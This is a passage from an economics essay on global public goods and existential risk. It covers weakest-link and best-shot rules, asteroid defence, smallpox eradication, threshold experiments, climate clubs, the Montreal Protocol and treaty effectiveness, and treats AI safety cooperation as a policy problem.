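Under the best-shot rule, the country doing 5 would have to add at least 4 before it made any difference. Under the weakest-link rule, the last country can raise everyone's protection to 2, but going higher would also require more from the next-lowest country. With a threshold of 20, the countries get no benefit until they add four more units, at which point they get the full benefit.

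Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) divides global public goods along similar lines, into single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. A separate chapter covers mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. Many real cases fall between the single-best-effort and weakest-link extremes. Cornes's *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest efforts matter most but the others still count, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest matter most.

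### How much free-riding to expect

The two nations in the earlier example each have an income of 90, and each wants protection equal to half of its resources. (A nation will want this if its welfare is its protection multiplied by the income it has left.) When protection is the sum of their efforts, each nation spends 30 and they get 60 units of protection. If they had decided together, they would have chosen 90.

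Under the best-shot rule, one nation spends 45 and the other spends nothing, though they would again do best to spend 90 and split the cost. Under the weakest-link rule, each spends 45 on its own part of the wall, and no agreement could improve on that.

| Rule | Protection if each decides alone | Best joint level | Share supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| Best shot | 45 | 90 | 50% |
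| Weakest link | 45 | 45 | 100% |

Hirshleifer found that the same ranking holds in general. Compared with a sum, the weakest-link rule makes undersupply much milder and the best-shot rule makes it worse. Under the weakest-link rule, a nation that neglects its stretch of wall gets wet, and nobody else can make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, the nation that pays has 45 left and the other has 90, so each would much rather the other paid. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the ranking with real players and strongly confirmed it. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

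Under the weakest-link rule, though, two nations that expect little of each other can both stay at a low level of protection, because neither has a reason to build more than the other. Poverty can also keep protection low. Suppose the second nation's income is 30 instead of 90. It spends 15, and protection is 15 for both. If the rich nation gives it 10, the poor one spends 20 and protection rises to 20, which leaves both better off. Aid to poorer countries is therefore much more useful for a weakest-link good than the neutrality theorem implies, because the theorem assumes that efforts add up.

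### Asteroids: one country can be enough

A large asteroid would threaten every country, and a single mission might deflect it. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary on climate negotiations, describes a hypothetical asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. It concludes that one country would find it worthwhile to pay the whole cost of deflecting the asteroid.

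At the official American value of $14.2 million per life, removing a 1% chance of losing 340 million Americans is worth about $48 trillion to the United States, more than a year of its output. NASA's DART mission, which struck the 160-metre asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 and changed its orbit, cost about $325 million.

It is less obvious that a country would pay to look for undiscovered asteroids. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. If such an impact killed everyone, the expected loss would be 340 American lives per century, and preventing all of it would be worth about $48 million a year to the United States.

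The United States spends several times as much. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304 million for planetary defence, slightly more than in 2024, although the same request would have cut planetary science as a whole by about a third. Of the $304 million, $266 million was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. In May 2026 a House of Representatives committee proposed $284 million for the telescope in the following year (American Geophysical Union [AGU], 2026). NASA plans to cut planetary defence spending to around $80 million a year from 2028, once the telescope is built.

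Even $80 million is more than the risk of extinction alone would justify on these figures. The extra spending is probably due to smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region and are far more common than those that could end civilisation. A government has reason to protect its own people from the smaller ones, and the same telescope finds both. Asteroid defence is therefore an encouraging case partly because it is cheap and has these side benefits.

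Other countries are also working on asteroid defence rather than simply leaving it to the Americans. The European Space Agency spent about €363 million on Hera, a mission launched in 2024 to inspect Dimorphos after the impact. China plans an early-warning network, including spacecraft that can spot asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun (Andrew Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*). It is also studying a deflection test in which a spacecraft would hit an asteroid about 30 metres across at about 9 kilometres a second (Sun, 2026, *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense*).

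A second programme is a backup in practice, though it would be a waste under a strict best-shot rule. If two independent attempts each have a 90% chance of deflecting an asteroid, there is a 99% chance that at least one works. Countries may also be unwilling to rely on a foreign power. A push that was too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another, so who controls the mission would matter even if countries agreed on who should pay.

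### Smallpox: the last country decides

Before the world set out to eradicate smallpox, the disease killed more than a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home, but they had to keep vaccinating in case a traveller brought it back, and the vaccine was costly and occasionally dangerous. They could stop only when smallpox was gone everywhere, so a single infected country could force all the others to keep paying for vaccination.

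The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. Its official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), puts the cost at about $300 million. The infected countries paid about two thirds of this, and foreign donors paid about $98 million. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, also gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over the years. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions against the disease, so eradication saved it more each year than all the foreign donors had contributed to the campaign.

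With returns like these, a donor could gain from paying for a campaign in another country. The infected countries had even more to gain, since their own people were dying, and no government wanted to keep the disease. Smallpox was also easier to eradicate because it has no animal host and causes an obvious rash. Health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it instead of vaccinating everyone.

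For a weakest-link good such as smallpox eradication, a country that cannot do its part is as serious a problem as one that refuses. The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people he had met, the disease might still be circulating. According to the Resources commentary, Somalia then had a government that could help, but that government fell in 1991, and it is doubtful that eradication would succeed if the world had to attempt it under later conditions. Wild polio has persisted for decades along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan for similar reasons.

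Some danger from smallpox remained after eradication. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer who worked in the building. From then on, the world's safety from smallpox depended on the laboratories that still held the virus.

### When separate risks add up

Suppose ten nations each run a laboratory that has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that their accidents are independent. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. Now nine of them improve their safety and cut their risk to 0.1%. The total becomes

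1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.99 ≈ 1.9%

The tenth nation now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If it also cut its risk to 0.1%, the total would fall to 1.0%.

Small independent risks nearly add up, so the nations' efforts combine much more like a sum than by a weakest-link rule, and each nation has the usual temptation to free-ride. This is true even though one accident anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe and the least careful nation is now the biggest danger. The other nine nations removed 7.7 of the original 9.6 percentage points of risk without any help from the tenth, whereas under a weakest-link rule they would have achieved nothing.

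The picture changes when one nation is very dangerous.

| Risk from the tenth nation | Total if the other nine run 1% each | Total if the other nine run 0.1% each | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 54.3% | 50.4% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 90.1% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The more likely the tenth nation is to cause a catastrophe, the less the others gain from being careful. Safety is a weakest-link good only near the bottom of the table. If the risks are not independent, for instance because every laboratory relies on the same faulty equipment, the ten nations' total risk is lower than 9.6%, and one repair might help everyone.

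### AI and engineered pandemics

Neither AI nor engineered pandemics fit a single rule, because each danger calls for several kinds of work.

| Task | Closest rule | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a way to make AI safer | Best shot | Others have to learn of it and use it |
| Avoiding accidents among many AI developers | Sum of separate risks | One reckless developer can outweigh the rest |
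| Not building a dangerous AI system at all | Weakest link | A developer far behind leaves the others time |
| Designing a vaccine | Best shot | Somebody has to make and deliver the doses |
| Preventing escapes from laboratories | Sum of separate risks | One reckless laboratory can outweigh the rest |
| Watching for new diseases | Between a sum and a weakest link | An outbreak may begin where nobody is looking |

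#### Safety research

If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, every developer can use it, and a second discovery of the same method adds little. A country might even give such a method to a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

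AI safety research does not always meet that second condition. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make a system more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Other research, such as testing whether a model could help to build a biological weapon, involves information that governments want to keep secret. A country may therefore do excellent safety research and share none of it, and then the best shot protects only those who developed it. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification and on shared protocols may be better suited to cooperation between rivals.

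Developers also have to adopt a method after it is published, and some may find it too slow or expensive to use. If the method cuts each developer's risk from 1% to 0.1%, and nine out of ten developers adopt it, the total risk is the same 1.9% as in the laboratory example, and 1 percentage point of that comes from the developer that didn't adopt it.

#### Restraint

AI is a weakest-link problem only if, when most developers hold back, another will almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe anyway. People usually call it one because a single uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, could be enough to cause such a catastrophe, and they say the same of a single engineered pathogen. That reason is not sufficient, because any one of the ten laboratories could also have caused a catastrophe, and partial cooperation still removed most of the risk.

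The claim that restraint on AI is useless unless every country joins is plausible in the long run, if building a superintelligence is nearly certain to end badly and somebody will eventually build one, but much less plausible over a few years. If the two leading countries stopped and the next was five years behind, they would have five years to do safety research or persuade the third country to join them. The third country would also have fewer discoveries to copy. Restraint by a few leaders is therefore worth a good deal even without universal agreement, although its value shrinks as the technology becomes cheaper and more countries can afford it.

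Engineered pandemics are closer to the weakest-link case in one respect, because far more people could acquire the means to cause one. But countries can defend themselves after a release with vaccines, protective equipment and early detection. If these defences became good enough, carelessness in one country would no longer endanger everyone. There may be no comparable defence against a superintelligence, though some people hope the first safe one could protect the world from later, unsafe ones. On that view, AI is a best-shot problem, and the priority is to make the leading project safe. That hope depends on the safest project also being first, which the racing models give little reason to expect.

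Restraint on AI also differs from smallpox eradication in its incentives. Hirshleifer's hopeful result holds because nobody profits from having the lowest wall, and no country profited from having the last case of smallpox. A country that keeps building AI while others hold back may gain wealth and military power. Restraint can therefore combine the problems of two rules, because one defector can undo everyone's work and each country has a strong reason to defect. This may be why Barrett treats mutual restraint separately from weakest links.

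### Experiments with a shared target

When protection works only if total contributions reach a threshold, there are often two possible outcomes in theory: either everyone contributes enough, or everyone expects failure and contributes nothing. Researchers have studied which outcome to expect by having people play games for real money.

The best-known design comes from Manfred Milinski and colleagues in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, all six kept the money they had left. If it did not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

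| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money left if nobody gives | Money left if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where half of the groups failed even though contributing was worth five times as much as giving up. The last row is not evidence of free-riding, because the danger was so small relative to the cost of preventing it that players were better off keeping their money.

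#### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players are unsure about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

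When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight out of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group bought enough to be safe. Players in that version proposed an average target of 166, pledged a total of about 158 and bought 77. Making the loss uncertain as well hardly changed the result.

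Contributions collapse when the threshold is uncertain because an extra chip is then worth less to its buyer than it costs. If a group has bought 149 chips and knows that it needs 150, one more expensive chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15, so members share an interest in meeting the target. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The whole group gains €2 from the chip, but each member does better by leaving others to buy it, as in ordinary free-riding.

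More generally, let X be each player's loss, c the price of an expensive chip, b what each chip pays to each player and w the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. If the others do their part, buying the last chip is worthwhile when

X/w + b ≥ c, or w ≤ X/(c − b)

With these prices, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges on both sides of this limit, again with ten groups for each.

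| Threshold | Width | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

(The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same games.) In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation declined where the formula predicts, although players beyond the limit still bought more chips, mainly cheap ones, than pure self-interest would suggest.

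For existential risk, the formula gives more reason for hope than the experiments do, because the limit on uncertainty rises in proportion to the potential loss. If players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for everyone to prefer contributing their share, provided the others did too. A government that believed its whole population was at stake might contribute despite great uncertainty about how much is enough. But it would have to believe that such a threshold exists, and that its own contribution had a real chance of determining whether the threshold was reached. Nobody knows how many safety measures would make advanced AI safe, or whether any number would.

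Learning more about the threshold may help less if it happens late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, they learned either that it was between $84 and $156 or that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent catastrophe.

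#### From students to states

These games are good at isolating causes. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the threshold, so they can be fairly confident that this was why cooperation collapsed. No comparison of real treaties could isolate a cause so well. The games also show that a theory's prediction can hold even when the players are confused, generous or suspicious.

The results are a much poorer guide to how often states would succeed. Every player in Barrett and Dannenberg's games had the same money and options, and accepted the experimenters' account of the danger. Governments differ enormously in wealth and often disagree about whether there is a danger. They also have options the students lacked, such as threatening trade sanctions or inspecting one another. The stakes in the games were limited, since an experimenter can hardly ask students to risk everything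 they have. Each version was also played by only ten groups, so a success rate of 50% or 80% is a rough estimate.

A later study, *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), came a little closer to diplomacy by dividing groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who decided for the country. In the first game, 33% of these groups reached the target, compared with 60% of groups of six people who played for themselves. Players then tended to re-elect the representatives who had contributed least. Selfish representatives often did well for their countries because fairer ones made up the difference, but this strategy is risky because the fairer ones could refuse.

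Across all versions of the experiment, the share of groups that reached the target rose with practice, from 40% in the first game to 67% in the third. States can learn in the same way from repeated dealings over trade or fisheries, but they could not try again after an existential catastrophe.

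## How an agreement can hold without a world government

A treaty could commit each nation to its share of the work on existential risk, but nations can free-ride on the treaty by not signing it. The economist William Nordhaus made this problem the subject of a presidential address to the American Economic Association. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he calls it the "Westphalian dilemma", after the 1648 peace treaty that economists and lawyers usually credit with establishing state sovereignty.

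A treaty can fail because members cheat or because countries never join. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both compliance and participation. Punishing cheats alone is not enough, because a state can escape the punishment by leaving. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when the country was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

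### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining, given what everyone else has decided. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem. Karp (2018) describes the two-stage game that economists usually use to study these agreements. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

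Suppose each of 100 identical nations can give up 2.5 units to provide a benefit of 1 unit to every nation, including itself. A nation that acts alone loses 1.5 units, so without an agreement no nation acts. If all 100 act, each receives 100 units and gives up 2.5, and the world gains 9,750.

A coalition of two would not act, because each member would give up 2.5 and receive only 2. A coalition of three would act, because each member would gain 0.5 overall. A coalition of three is also stable. If one member left, the other two would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing. An outsider already receives 3 without contributing, and would net only 1.5 if it joined.

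A coalition of four is unstable. Each member gains 1.5, but a member that left would gain 3, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to act. The coalition shrinks to three. Its members gain 0.5 each and the 97 outsiders gain 3 each, for a total of 292.5, which is 3% of what was possible.

The stable coalition is the smallest one whose members find it worthwhile to act, because only in that coalition would one member's departure lead the rest to stop acting. The stable coalition is therefore larger when the action is more expensive.

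| Cost of the action | Stable coalition | World's gain from it | Possible gain | Gain that nations miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 292.5 | 9,750 | 9,457.5 |
| 20.5 | 21 | 1,669.5 | 7,950 | 6,280.5 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 2,524.5 | 4,950 | 2,425.5 |
| 90.5 | 91 | 864.5 | 950 | 85.5 |

Nations form a broad coalition only when they have little to gain from it. According to Karp, early work on environmental agreements also found that large, effective agreements were least likely where the potential gains were greatest. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that for some problems even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 can.

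These nations can only act or not act, but Nordhaus lets countries choose how far to cut their emissions and gets an equally discouraging result. Ten identical countries split into five pairs, and their carbon price (a charge on each tonne emitted) is twice what they would set alone but only a fifth of the efficient level. A coalition raises its price with each new member because it takes one more country's losses into account, and a higher price increases what a member saves by leaving.

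### Penalties and minimum participation

In a full coalition of 100 nations, each gains 97.5. A nation that leaves gains 99, because the others keep reducing the risk without it. Leaving therefore brings it an extra 1.5, so a penalty on outsiders of more than 1.5 makes full membership stable. The nations then gain a total of 9,750, and they never have to impose the penalty because no nation is outside.

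Full membership is harder to reach than to keep. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each member's restriction costs each outsider 0.02. Three members can impose a loss of only 0.06, so nobody joins them. Outsiders gain by joining only if there are at least 76 members, whose restrictions cost each outsider 1.52 or more. A coalition of 50 would lose members until only three were left.

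A minimum participation rule can get a treaty past this point. If the treaty takes effect only after 76 nations have ratified it, those that ratify early contribute nothing until then. The 76th nation has a strong reason to ratify, because doing so raises its gain from 0 to 73.5. The remaining 24 then face a penalty larger than what they would save by staying out, so they join too.

A minimum participation rule is a good way to start a treaty, but the members need some other means of holding it together, such as penalties. If a treaty needed all 100 nations to ratify it, each nation's ratification would be decisive, and each would do best to ratify if the others would stick to the rule. But if 99 ratified and one refused, the 99 would each gain 96.5 by going ahead without it and nothing by sticking to the rule. The holdout can therefore expect them to drop the rule and let it free-ride.

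### Payments and reciprocity

Members can also pay outsiders to act. In the example, a coalition of three gains 3 in total from each outsider's action, and an outsider needs only slightly more than 1.5 to take it. If the three paid all 97 outsiders, each payer would gain about 49 instead of 0.5. Each outsider would gain about 99, so every nation would rather receive payments than make them. Real nations differ, which makes it easier to settle who pays. A rich country with a large stake can gain by paying a poor one even if the poor one gains more.

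Nordhaus is wary of payments because countries can fight over them. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating, they start with 100 each, and any two can change how the total is divided. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. One way to limit this is to pay countries only what it costs them to comply, which leaves much less to bargain over.

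States also deal with one another year after year, so they can answer cheating by doing less themselves. If all 100 nations threatened to abandon the treaty forever when anyone cheated, each would have to give up 97.5 every year to punish a gain of 1.5, and they would be very tempted to forgive the cheat. A milder rule works better. If one nation skips its action this year, two others, chosen in advance, skip theirs next year. The cheat gains 1.5 and then loses 2. Each of the two punishers loses 2 in benefits but saves 2.5, so they are willing to punish. The rule deters any nation that values next year's benefits at more than three quarters of this year's.

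*How to cooperate in the emissions game* develops a more refined version called Linear Compensation. Countries that fall short in one period take on larger obligations in the next and the others take on smaller ones, while the total stays the same. The paper proves that under certain conditions no country or group of countries gains by departing from this strategy. Nordhaus doubts that such schemes can work among many countries, because the punishments often hurt those who carry them out. He calls these punishments internal penalties, since members punish a free-rider by withholding the public good itself. An external penalty, such as a tariff, uses another relationship that the free-rider values.

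Internal penalties are particularly unappealing for existential risk. A government that closed its disease laboratories because a rival had neglected similar ones would endanger its own people.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes an agreement in which every member sets a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. Members also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, whether or not its production emitted much carbon, because the tariff is meant to make staying out expensive.

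The table shows the choice facing the United States if other high-income countries have joined, with a minimum price of $25 a tonne and a tariff of 4%. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate costs and benefits | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| Effects on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

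The United States would save $8.2 billion a year by staying out if there were no tariff, but the tariff makes joining clearly better. Most of the trade gain comes from taxing imports from non-members, so it disappears as they join. Once every other country is a member, only the threat of tariffs keeps the United States in. Nordhaus estimates that a 2% tariff would then cost it $10 billion a year, slightly more than it would save by leaving.

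Nordhaus tested clubs among 15 regions of the world with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

| Minimum carbon price | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of 3% secures all the gains from cooperation |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of 3% secures all the gains from cooperation |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% secures more than 90% of the gains |
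| $100 | 72% | Few of the gains, except with the highest tariffs |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also ran the model without penalties, starting from a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

The $100 club fails because the cost to members rises with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out does not. The same limit would apply to existential risk. To avoid a tariff of a few per cent, a government might pay for disease monitoring, but it would be unlikely to give up a technology that it expected to bring military dominance.

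Later models support the basic idea. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares a club with carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them. The European Union began taxing imports such as steel and cement this way in January 2026. Even the best-designed border taxes achieved only 3.4% of what an ideal global carbon price would add to countries' separate efforts. Border taxes don't cover emissions from making things that countries do not trade. If the tax is based on the average emissions of a firm's industry in its country, it also gives the firm little reason to reduce its own.

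A club does far better, though its success depends on who founds it. If the European Union and the United States start the club, every country will accept a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, and global emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder, the highest acceptable price rises to $89 and the cut in emissions to 28%, about two thirds of the ideal cut. The European Union alone could achieve a third of the ideal cut. A few large markets may be enough to start a global agreement, but the result is much weaker if one of the largest refuses. Iverson (2024) proposes a looser, two-tier club in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by setting a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. This achieves a third of the efficient cut in emissions.

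#### Objections to the club

Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate with tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, drop this assumption and find that the club works in fewer circumstances. Linking trade to climate then produces either a prisoner's dilemma, in which the club fails, or a coordination game, in which countries cooperate only if enough of them expect the others to. In the second case, a failed attempt can start a trade war.

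Barrett and Dannenberg also had people play the coordination version for money. Some groups never tried linking the two issues, and some that tried failed to coordinate. Groups did better when trade was worth a lot relative to the public good. When trade was worth less, the best rule linked the issues only if a large enough majority voted for it, and then committed everyone who had voted yes to supplying the public good. This rule closely resembles a minimum participation clause, and it made a trade war very unlikely.

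Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, also allow for retaliation. They find that tariffs help to stabilise coalitions above a certain size, but retaliation can break up smaller ones. A club that starts with a few minor economies could therefore be worse than none. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's clubs succeed despite retaliation, probably because they start with very large markets.

Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have to treat one another equally, and the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* notes that amending this rule would take a unanimous vote. Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the countries that the club would penalise would have to consent to the amendment, so the difficulty of getting free-riders to agree would remain. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club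 that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club designed to comply with existing law. Members would have to act at home before restricting trade, and the club would accept any form of regulation that achieves the goal. The paper predicts that a WTO panel would uphold the scheme, but acknowledges that it raises unsettled legal questions.

Nordhaus himself warns that a club could damage a trading system that took decades to build, and says governments should adopt one only if the climate benefits justify that risk. No government has adopted one. The G7 countries founded a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price and no tariffs on outsiders.

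### The Montreal Protocol

The leading example of a treaty that overcame free-riding is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

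The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had finished establishing the cause. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it several times, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996.

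#### National costs and benefits

Protecting the ozone layer was never a prisoner's dilemma for some countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and yield it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Sunstein (2019) likewise concludes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that unilateral action was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. Climate policy is very different, because in Nordhaus's model the United States loses by joining a climate agreement unless other countries penalise it for staying out.

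Poorer countries had less reason to act. They used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators. They also put a lower monetary value on reducing the risk of cancer decades later. If China and India had stayed out of the agreement, their growing use could eventually have cancelled much of what the rich countries achieved.

#### How the treaty brought countries in

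Slides published by the American National Academies attribute the treaty's success to permanent limits, controls on both production and consumption, payment of the extra costs of complying, trade restrictions, and rules on participation and compliance.

The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it. Members then stopped buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to non-members and stopped buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners, as in the example where every member adds 0.02 to the penalty. The restrictions also kept CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. South Korea, a growing exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992.

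China and India refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the members decided to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, a small amount compared with the benefits to the United States alone. Developing countries also had about ten years longer to comply.

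#### Results

Every country in the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out 98% of the substances it controls, according to *Lessons for COP30* (Jenish, 2025). In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

There has been at least one serious breach of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect this breach from a distance because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but most activities that add to existential risk can't be detected this way.

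Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to phase these down too, again with restrictions on trade with non-members. The Institute of Global Politics' *How Economics Can Tackle the ‘Wicked Problem’ of Climate Change* (2023) contrasts this with the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, whose pledges are voluntary and too small to meet its goal. In 2008 Barrett had recommended that governments make separate climate agreements on individual gases, partly because trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a single large treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy.

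#### How much the treaty changed

Some scholars argue that the treaty mostly recorded what states would have done anyway. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whose work Sunstein cites, examined CFC cuts in 61 countries in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits took effect. They found that the cuts were consistent with each country following its own interest, and suggested that the treaty might have been more symbolic than cooperative. Rosenberg (2024) claims in *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?* that governments could impose a worldwide ban only once companies in rich countries were producing cheaper alternatives to CFCs.

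The order of events does not fit Rosenberg's claim well. The expectation of a ban probably led to the substitutes for CFCs more than the other way around. DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations advanced. In March 1988, six months after countries had signed the treaty, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The first substitutes for use in refrigerators cost more than the CFCs they replaced.

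Murdoch and Sandler's argument is stronger, but it covers only the early cuts. The United States would probably have reduced its CFC use without a treaty, since it had so much to gain. China and India probably would not have given up CFCs as quickly without the fund. The treaty probably made the most difference to countries that had little reason of their own to act, and to how quickly and deeply other countries cut their use.

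Large countries would gain from paying for some kinds of protection, such as early warning of pandemics, even if no other country did. Such protection resembles the ozone case, and payments and trade measures might extend it to countries with less to gain. Restraint on a profitable technology is less like the ozone case, because companies that stopped making CFCs could sell the replacements.

### What studies of other treaties have found

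One success could be a fluke, so it helps to look at many treaties. Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years collecting quantitative studies of whether treaties achieve their aims, and published the results in 2022 in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched more than 24,000 records and found 224 such studies, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to be combined statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

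Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms, meaning provisions to punish members that break the rules.

| Policy area | Treaties studied | With enforcement | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistently as intended |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None that was statistically significant |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | None that was statistically significant |

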